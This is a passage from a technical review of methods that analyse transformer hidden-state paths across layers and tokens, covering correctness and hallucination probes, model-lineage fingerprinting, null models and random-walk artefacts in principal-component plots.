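$$D^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell} = \|h_{t,\ell} - h_{t-1,\ell}\|, \qquad D^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell} = \|h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,\ell-1}\|.$$

The first distance is a step along the horizontal trajectory, from one generated token to the next, and the second is the update length. In Qwen3 0.6B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, both distances tended to be larger in correct answers, especially near the end. The difference in token-to-token steps appeared across many of the upper layers, while the difference in update length was concentrated in a few. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, showed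 little difference in either distance.

They combined the two distances in a score called StALT, which needs no training:

$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,D^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell}, \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{\exp(D^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(D^{\text{layer}}_{t,k}/\tau)}.$$

StALT is the average step between neighbouring tokens, with more weight on the layers that make long updates. With the default setting $\tau = 1$, a layer whose update is 10 units longer than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. On the maths problems of MATH-500, each of the three Qwen3 models had the same AUROC, to four decimal places, at $\tau = 1$ as in the limit $\tau \to 0$, where only the layer with the longest update counts. In these models, StALT therefore measures almost entirely horizontal movement at one layer per token, and the depth trajectory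 only determines which layer is used.

The AUROCs on MATH-500 were as follows, with shorter answers counted as more likely to be right:

| Model | Answer length | Token probability | Mean update length | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
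| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (non-reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (non-reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

StALT predicts correctness better than token probability here, but not consistently better than answer length. In the Qwen3 family, it did better than length in 9 of 15 comparisons across five datasets, by at most 0.05. In SmolLM3 and gpt-oss-20b, length was the better predictor on all five. When Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3 4B's answers by length, StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, so in that model it isn't just a substitute for length. They didn't compare it with a trained probe on a single layer.

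Mean update length, the only column that measures the depth trajectory alone, is close to useless for predicting correctness in the reasoning models. In the two non-reasoning models the relationship is reversed, with longer updates in wrong answers. A rule such as "more movement means a better answer" would therefore fail when applied to a different kind of model.

### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source text. *ICR Probe* (2025) proposed detecting hallucinations from how layers update the hidden state instead of from the state itself, and reported better results with fewer parameters. Later comparisons have been less favourable.

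Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared detectors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of true and false answers. A regularised logistic regression on one hidden state reached an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer and 0.941 at the middle layer. The ICR Probe reached 0.578, but it was designed for answers that a model generates and these were already written, so the comparison doesn't refute its original results. A detector using only answer length reached at most 0.610.

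Most of the signal in this experiment lay along a single direction, which Lee and colleagues found by subtracting the average state for true answers from the average state for false ones. Position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the states reduced detection to chance. Averaging the predictions of probes at five layers gave 0.954, hardly better than the best single layer. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger benefit from combining layers, 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer. But combining layers can help by supplying more states, whatever the shape of the path between them.

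A more direct test of updates comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*. Their probe, DRIFT, takes the states at four depths in the upper part of a network and reads the differences between every pair, along with each pair's cosine similarity and distance. They compared it with a probe that reads the states of several of these layers side by side and with SAPLMA, an older probe that reads one layer. Averaged over twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

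| Input to the probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers (DRIFT) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| States of several layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| State of one layer (SAPLMA) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

Simple algebra makes this result unsurprising. A linear probe multiplies its input by a vector of weights $w$, and

$$w \cdot (h_b - h_a) = w \cdot h_b - w \cdot h_a.$$

A linear probe that reads the hidden states from two layers can already compute anything that a linear probe on their difference can. Taking the difference only discards what the states have in common. The cosines and distances are the only new features, and they evidently didn't help. HalluShift, a detector that uses a single cosine distance between two layers, scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B.

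Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that detectors can succeed by picking up on wording. In HaluEval, a dataset with ready-made answers, a measure of word overlap that used no language model reached 0.98. DRIFT reached 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Even on HaluBench, the text-only measure reached 0.77. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, DRIFT and SAPLMA were both slightly below chance. (The paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own table gives 0.78 for a probe that compares the states from ten sampled answers.)

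Detectors transferred poorly between datasets, whichever representation they used. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one of six datasets and tested it on another, only 1 of the 30 combinations gave an AUROC above 0.61 (0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench). In the single-layer experiments of Lee and colleagues, the true–false directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. A direction learned from ready-made answers gave an AUROC of 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5 7B generated itself.

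### Identifying where a model came from

Paths have been more successful at predicting which model produced them. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* to test whether one language model derives from another, for example because someone copied and modified its weights. They run both models on the same 200 prompts and record three numbers for the last token at each layer: the relative length of the update, its change since the previous layer, and the distance of the state from its starting point. They then subtract each layer's average over all prompts to find which prompts move the state more or less than usual at that layer. Because the results consist only of lengths, they can be compared between models whose coordinates don't correspond.

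To get the similarity score, the method takes the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers for each prompt at matching relative depths, then averages the cosines. The test covered 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. REEF, which compares hidden states at a single layer, labelled every pair as related.

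The threshold exaggerates that contrast. REEF's average similarity was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated ones, so a higher threshold would have separated many of them, but not all. In a smaller test that corrected REEF's scores for a statistical bias, Qwen3 1.7B was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

Comparing paths also revealed a relationship between models that comparing weights missed. CodeLlama 7B is Llama 2 7B after further training on 500 billion tokens. Its path similarity to the original was 0.999, while a method based on the weights gave a similarity of 0.018. Across five sets of prompts, the related model's path similarity stayed well above that of unrelated models. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to evade detection. The similarity fell towards −1 on the prompts used for the attack but stayed above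 0.5 on the owner's private prompts.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the shape of the path. Relative update length alone identified 98% of related pairs with no false alarms. Distance from the start identified 96%, with false alarms for 7% of unrelated pairs. In a model whose hidden state grows much longer, that distance is close to the length of the current state, and measuring that length doesn't require the rest of the path. The study doesn't test a fingerprint made only from state lengths.

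The label being predicted describes the model rather than an answer, so answer length and output confidence are not natural competing predictors. If model families differ this reliably in how far each prompt moves the hidden state, a correctness detector built for one family may not work on another.

### Smooth paths to wrong answers

The shape of a path can predict an error without causing it. A hard question might lead to both a wrong answer and unusual updates, and a classifier would then detect errors from the path's shape even if the shape had no effect on the answer. Testing for causation requires changing the shape while keeping other influences on the answer fixed.

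Furuya and Tanimura made less specific interventions, changing the model's training, prompt or mode. Their results still count against the simple causal story that more movement produces better answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on worked solutions raised its accuracy slightly on the same problems while StALT fell steadily. Putting more of the solution in the prompt raised accuracy while StALT fell among both correct and incorrect answers. Switching on the model's thinking mode raised accuracy and lowered StALT on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. The researchers interpret the first two results as a reduced need for internal reasoning, but acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate a single causal mechanism.

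Lee and colleagues intervened on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing the states along the direction associated with false answers made the model less truthful, and projecting that direction out made it more truthful. This is evidence that the direction affects answers, but not that the path's shape does, because the intervention changes where the state is.

The toy network with coordinates $(x, y, z)$ shows that the shape of a path may reveal little about the answer. If the network starts at $(-1, 0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0)$, every state and update changes sign. Update lengths, cosine scores and turning angles stay the same, but the output is −1 instead of 1. If 1 is the right answer, no measure based on lengths and angles can distinguish the right path from the wrong one. The shape can also change without affecting the answer. If transition 2 added $200x$ to $z$ instead of $2x$, the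 path length would rise from 3 to 201, but the output would stay the same.

Knowing that a path has settled also does not reveal whether the answer is right. In the tanh network, a state that starts at −0.9 moves to −0.99975 in one layer and then hardly moves again. If the right answer is positive, the network has settled on the wrong one. Later layers may barely change a state because it encodes a fact or a common misconception from the training text.

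TruthfulQA, whose questions invite such misconceptions, provides some indirect evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how much the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B varied across ten sampled answers to the same question. A probe based on this variation scored 0.27, far below chance, which they attribute to low variation when the model confidently repeats a myth. The model's token probabilities didn't distinguish the errors from correct answers either, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Because the variation was measured between answers rather than between layers, these results show that a model can be consistently wrong but don't show whether its hidden states changed smoothly across layers.

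## What a recorded path can show about computation

Claims about what a particular layer computes often rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Some measure of the path, such as update length or turning angle, peaks at one transition.
2. The measure tracks processing, so a high value means that the layer does a lot of work.
3. The result of that work reaches the output.

The conclusion is that the network performs a named computation there, such as working out which meaning of "bank" a sentence intends.

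A peak alone means little, because every finite sequence has a maximum. If the measure were pure noise, the highest value among 32 layers would typically lie about two standard deviations above the average. A real peak should recur on texts not used to find it and remain under reasonable changes to the measure. For example, because the hidden state grows with depth, update length can peak in late layers where its length relative to the hidden state is low.

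Movement of the hidden state is not a reliable sign of processing. The toy network's longest update, at transition 2, has no effect on the output. OLMo loses much of its accuracy when layer 16 is removed, even though that layer barely changes the state's direction. To defend the second premise, one needs a definition of processing that doesn't refer to movement.

Whether the work reaches the output is a question for interventions, with the caution that self-repair can hide a layer's contribution.

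Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish which computation the layer performs. Suppose a measure peaks at layer 12 on sentences with ambiguous words, and skipping layer 12 ruins the model's answers. The layer might resolve the ambiguity, or it might supply grammatical information that every answer needs. A more specific test would use two sentences containing "bank", one about a river and one about money, and patch layer 12's update from the first into the second. If the layer resolves the ambiguity, the model's answers about "bank" in the second sentence should then fit a riverbank, while its answers to unrelated questions about that sentence should stay the same.

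### The same path from different rules

Two networks can produce identical paths and outputs by different mechanisms. Suppose transition 3 of the toy network added $0.9x$ to $y$ instead of multiplying $y$ by 10. If the network starts at $(s, 0, 0)$, the state before transition 3 is $(s, 0.1s, 2s)$, and both rules turn it into $(s, s, 2s)$. All the states, updates and outputs match for every value of $s$, but other properties differ:

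| Property, starting at $(1, 0, 0)$ | Transition 3 multiplies $y$ by 10 | Transition 3 adds $0.9x$ to $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of transition 3 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Gain of the whole network | 10.05 | 2.62 |
| Drop in output when transition 1 is skipped | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Drop in output when transition 3 is skipped | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output if $y$ is set to 0 before transition 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The two rules' updates differ by $9y - 0.9x$, which is zero whenever $y = 0.1x$. Every state that reaches transition 3 meets that condition.

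The same construction works for any layer. Take a finite set of recorded states that enter layer $\ell$, and let $g$ be any smooth function that is zero at all of them. Replacing the layer's function $f_\ell$ with $f_\ell + g$ leaves every recorded path and output unchanged. But the Jacobian of $g$ at those states can be any matrix, so the paths don't determine the layer's Jacobian even at those states.

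Recording more inputs only slowly narrows down what a layer could be computing. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 last-token states span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. Even if a layer were purely linear, these states would leave its response undetermined in at least 3,096 independent directions. In the toy network, a single input of a different kind would distinguish the two rules, since starting at $(0, 1, 0)$ gives an output of 10 under one rule and 1 under the other.

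This limit applies to conclusions drawn only from recorded states, including conclusions based on a classifier trained on those states. Anyone who can record hidden states usually also has the weights, and can tell the two rules apart by computing a Jacobian or changing $y$.

Together with the output head, a path determines each update's direct contribution to the output, which is the same in both toy networks. A path can also rule out explanations. For example, if two prompts lead to identical states for all tokens after layer 10, no later layer can process the prompts differently.

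Researchers can test whether separately trained networks reach similar states by different means. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, starting each run from different random weights. They trained each variant with two to eight layers 50 times and each with twelve layers five times. They then matched each attention head in one run to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer variant, the average similarity of these matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

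The hidden states were more consistent between runs than the heads were, which fits the idea of similar paths with different mechanisms, but the two figures are on different scales. Bali and colleagues compared heads using cosines between attention matrices, and hidden states using centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs and ignores rotations. The effect of the optimiser is more suggestive. Switching to one with a different form of weight decay made the heads of deeper models more alike across runs but changed the models' perplexity and the consistency of their hidden states very little.

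### Changing the coordinates

Many path measures also depend on the units in which a network stores its state. Suppose the toy network stored $z$ at a hundredth of its size, so that transition 2 added $0.02x$ instead of $2x$. The output would be the same for every input, and so would the effect of skipping any transition. The cosine scores would change completely:

| Transition | Cosine score, original $z$ | Cosine score, $z$ at a hundredth |
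|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds $0.1x$ to $y$) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 (adds to $z$) | 0.551 | 0.0002 |
| 3 (multiplies $y$ by 10) | 0.070 | 0.226 |

Transition 2 falls from the highest score to the lowest. Its gain falls too, from 2.41 to 1.01. More generally, if $A$ is an invertible matrix, one can replace every state $h$ with $Ah$ and adjust the rules and the output head to compensate. Each layer Jacobian then becomes

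$$J'_\ell = A J_\ell A^{-1},$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $J_\ell$ but generally different singular values. Distances, angles and gains all stay comparable only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling.

Normalisation layers rule out the hundredfold change to a single coordinate, because shrinking one entry makes RMSNorm enlarge the others. In the toy state after transition 2, the change would reduce the root mean square from 1.29 to 0.58 and make the normalised $x$ and $y$ 2.2 times as large. This enlargement varies from state to state, so no fixed adjustment to the weights could cancel it.

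A pre-norm model with RMSNorm, such as Llama, can be changed in two ways without changing its output. The whole residual stream can be multiplied by a constant, which leaves the output the same except for the effect of a tiny number added to avoid dividing by zero. The stream can also be rotated if the weight matrices that write to it and read from it are adjusted to match. Neither change affects relative lengths, cosines, turning angles or gains. But a rotation alters every measurement made on an individual coordinate, so a statement about "unit 1,415" describes one of many equivalent versions of the network. The trained coordinates are not interchangeable in practice, because massive activations concentrate in a few of them.

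GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the average of a state's entries before rescaling them. Adding 1,000 to every entry of the model's starting states would therefore leave all its predictions unchanged, because each sublayer and the output head would remove the addition. But the residual stream would carry the addition through every layer, so almost all the cosine scores would fall close to zero.

### What to compare a path with

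A null model shows what value a measure takes when the claimed structure is absent. Each common choice removes something different:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs and residual addition | Everything learned |
| Shuffled layers | The set of recorded states | Their order and continuity |
| Shuffled labels | The paths | The link between paths and labels |
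| Random walk | Addition and, if matched, update lengths | Any relation between updates |

If a trained network's path differs from that of an untrained network, such as the untrained OLMo, the difference must come from training, but not necessarily from the computation a researcher has in mind. Training also produces massive activations and hidden states with larger norms, and these alone affect many measures.

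Shuffling labels tests whether a measure is associated with a category more strongly than chance would explain, but not why. A measure that depended only on prompt length would easily pass this test if the reasoning prompts were longer than the others.

Shuffling layers is usually too weak a control, because it destroys the continuity that residual addition creates in any network. Research on human attention had the same problem. Many studies compared their measurements with versions shuffled in time and reported that people's attention switches rhythmically between objects, three to eight times a second. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* (Brookshire, 2022) simulated experiments in which accuracy followed a random walk with no rhythm. Two standard analyses based on shuffling found a rhythm in 46% and 84% of the simulations, although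 each should have had a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Brookshire instead fitted a model in which each value depends partly on the one before it, then used it to generate many artificial series that are smooth but have no rhythm. Using them as the comparison gave false alarms in 4.4% of the random-walk simulations. When he applied his methods to published data, he found no evidence of rhythmic switching.

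### Smooth curves from random walks

Plotting a path along its first two or three principal components can make a random path look organised. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis gives for a random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent random step:

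$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

If the walk has many steps and even more dimensions, its position along the $k$-th principal component and that component's share of the variance approach

$$p_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad r_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Other pairs form the looping patterns known as Lissajous curves. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the formula.

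This happens because the closer together two states are in the walk, the larger the proportion of steps they share. The principal components capture this gradual loss of similarity, which waves describe most efficiently. If the steps also have a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the rest are still waves.

The proof does not depend on what the steps represent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied it to a network's weights during training, but it also suits depth trajectories, which have far more dimensions than steps. A smooth arc across the layers is therefore not evidence of an organised computation. A large share of variance in two components also doesn't show that the path is low-dimensional, because a high-dimensional random walk produces the same result even though its steps are nearly at right angles to one another.

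Fernando and Guitchounts call the dynamics of Llama 3.1 8B "remarkably low-dimensional", partly because of the structure they saw in its principal components. The random-walk result doesn't apply directly because they pooled 1,000 texts, and separate random walks would go in unrelated directions rather than share an arc. A shared arc means that the updates have a part in common across texts. But the average path would still curve smoothly if that common part consisted of one fixed vector per sublayer, each unrelated to the next.

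A related result concerns attractors. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a constant pull towards a centre, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the current position disappears at each step. In many dimensions, such a walk starting at the centre moves outwards to a distance of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

step lengths and then wanders at that distance. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 2.3 step lengths. The rule pulls every state towards the centre, but the recorded path first moves away from it and never comes back.

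Neuroscientists have run into similar problems with principal components. In a commentary on a paper by Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that such methods optimise specific statistical properties of the data, and that the pattern that looks most intuitive can mislead. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes how small time shifts can create extra components. Suppose neuron $i$ carries the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$ as all the others, with strength $a_i$ and a small shift $\tau_i$. Then

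$$a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The analysis produces one component that resembles the signal and another that resembles its rate of change. Plotting one against the other gives a loop, even though the neurons carry only one signal and nothing rotates. The coordinates of a hidden state could produce the same loop if they all carried one signal that rose at a slightly different layer in each coordinate.

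### Ten rotations per unit

Fernando and Guitchounts built a plot of this kind directly. For each of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, they plotted the coordinate's value at 64 recording points against its own gradient, the rate at which the value changes between points. They joined the points in layer order and added up the changes in the curve's direction:

$$R = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_\ell \Delta\theta_\ell, \qquad \theta_\ell = \text{direction of the curve between points } \ell \text{ and } \ell + 1.$$

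The coordinates made an average of 10.74 full turns, and about zero when the researchers shuffled the layer order. The researchers interpret this as rotational dynamics characteristic of unstable periodic orbits.

In such a plot, any series that keeps rising and falling circles clockwise, whether or not it has a regular rhythm. The curve moves right in the upper half, where the gradient is positive and the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where the gradient is negative and the value is falling.

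One can calculate how many turns to expect from a random walk. Let the coordinate take independent Gaussian steps $\xi_\ell$ of equal typical size, and estimate its gradient from the points on either side, as numerical software usually does. The curve's direction at each step is then that of the vector

$$\left(\xi_\ell,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi_{\ell+1} - \xi_{\ell-1})\right).$$

Stretching the second entry by $\sqrt{2}$ simplifies the pattern without changing the average number of full turns. Each vector is then the previous one rotated clockwise by 90° and multiplied by $1/\sqrt{2}$, plus independent noise. The average change of direction is $90°/\sqrt{2}$, or 63.6°. Sixty-four points give 62 changes of direction, so a random walk should make about 11 full clockwise turns.

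This number is derived from the formula, not measured on Llama, and it depends on the assumptions. Estimating the gradient from only the next point would give about 8 turns. The count would be lower if updates tended to continue in the same direction and higher if they tended to reverse. But a coordinate with no periodic pattern can produce a count very close to 10.74, so the count is not evidence of periodic orbits.

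The comparison with shuffled layers can't detect this. If the pairs of values and gradients are in random order, any order is as likely as its reverse, so clockwise and anticlockwise turns cancel on average. The control would give about zero for any series, and an ordinary random walk would beat it easily. (Shuffling the values first and then recalculating the gradients would still produce circling, so the control presumably shuffled the finished pairs.)

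A better null model would still add up updates of the same lengths but remove any coordination between layers. One could give each of the 63 recorded updates a random sign and add them up again from the same starting state. This preserves the size of every update in every coordinate, including the growth with depth. A second set of artificial paths could also reproduce the correlation between neighbouring updates, as Brookshire's method does. A count well outside the range of both sets, or a cycle length that recurs across texts, would be evidence of rotation.

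Another useful check would be to count turns in a randomly rotated version of the residual stream. Llama computes the same outputs in any such version, so a property of its computation shouldn't depend on which version we choose. But a negative result would not rule out slow rotation, because Brookshire's method recovered few of the slowest and weakest rhythms in his simulations, and 64 points is a short series.

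### Turning angle as task complexity

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) argue from a peak in turning to a named computation. They compared the paths of 150 short prompts in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 and reported larger turning angles for reasoning and analogy prompts than for simple changes of wording. They suggest that the average turning angle reflects the complexity of the computation. They also report that turning is concentrated between 20% and 45% of the way through the network, and link this "computational inflection zone" to known mechanisms at similar depths.

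The paper's numbers are not reliable enough to use as evidence. The caption of its figure on ambiguous words attributes a 6.5-fold separation to "mock data", while the text reports a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2. The caption may be left over from a draft, but it makes it unclear which results come from running the models. Running the published code independently could settle this.

The design would allow other interpretations even if every number were right. Pandey and colleagues average the hidden states over a prompt's tokens, except for single-word concepts, where they use the last content token. Averaging shrinks the parts of an update that differ between tokens and keeps the part they share, so the turning angle can depend on the number of tokens. A very large state at the first token also affects the average more in a short prompt than in a long one. If the reasoning prompts were longer,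 either effect could separate them from the changes of wording.

The controls don't test whether length or vocabulary explains the difference. Shuffling the layers destroys continuity, as in the rotation study. Comparison with an untrained network tests whether the difference depends on trained weights, but trained weights also respond to length and vocabulary. The effects are said to "vanish" under the controls in the abstract and to "survive" them in the conclusion. Both words probably mean that the effects disappear where the null model should remove them, so the wording is confusing rather than contradictory.

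A stronger test would use pairs of prompts with the same length and nearly the same words, where only one prompt in each pair requires an inference. If the angle still differed, the next step would be to intervene, as Pandey and colleagues also suggest. They call all their findings "observational" and acknowledge that their geometry depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Tests against a known process

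The best way to check an interpretation method is to use it where the right answer is known. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The experimenter sets the probabilities of the moves and symbols, so the process is known exactly.

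The models had four hidden states and six symbols. In the easy version, three of the four states each had their own symbol, which they emitted 72–78% of the time. In the hard version, the states emitted nearly the same mix of symbols. Fifteen two-layer transformers, five for each of three difficulty levels, all learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as possible.

To recover the process, X sorted the hidden states after the second layer into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state of the Markov model and counted how often one cluster followed another. This is a horizontal trajectory, through the tokens at one layer, but the same kinds of null model apply to it. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, where lower is better:

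| Source of the clusters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random cluster labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, an untrained network does almost as well as the trained one, because recent symbols reveal most of the hidden states and even random weights pass on information about those symbols. With only the shuffled and random labels for comparison, this version would look like the clearest success. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit from training. In the hard version, the method recovers nothing, although the transformer predicts almost perfectly. An optimal predictor there assigns a probability to each of the four states, and these probabilities needn't fall into four clusters.

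Results from a linear probe call for similar caution. The probe could recover the optimal beliefs from the trained networks, but it did about equally well on untrained ones. A probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well as either.

X then replaced a hidden state with one from another sequence to test whether the clusters mattered to the output. In the easy version, a replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction far more than one from the same cluster (a divergence of 0.236 versus 0.009). The gap was about a third as large in the medium version and almost disappeared in the hard one.

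Another intervention replaced the hidden state with a cluster's average. The network should then predict the symbols that the matching Markov state emits. The table shows how far its predictions were from that target:

| Replacement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Average of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Average of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

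In the hard version, inserting the right average cuts the error by over 40%, but inserting a wrong average cuts it by almost exactly as much. The improvement must therefore come from something all the averages share, perhaps that they remove the details of a particular sequence. Without the wrong average for comparison, the improvement might be mistaken for proof that the network uses the cluster, so interventions need null models too.

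The method gets more help in the benchmark than it would in a real application, because X supplied the true number of hidden states and used the correct labels to match clusters to them. The interventions covered only one location in very small networks. A second set of transition probabilities produced the same decline from easy to hard, so the pattern doesn't depend on one process.

A similar benchmark for depth trajectories would need networks whose rule at each layer is known. The two versions of the toy network are a minimal example. A method for finding where a network amplifies $y$ should pick out transition 3 when that transition multiplies $y$ by 10, but not when it adds $0.9x$. Any method that uses only the paths from $(s, 0, 0)$ cannot distinguish the two versions, because those paths are the same in both.
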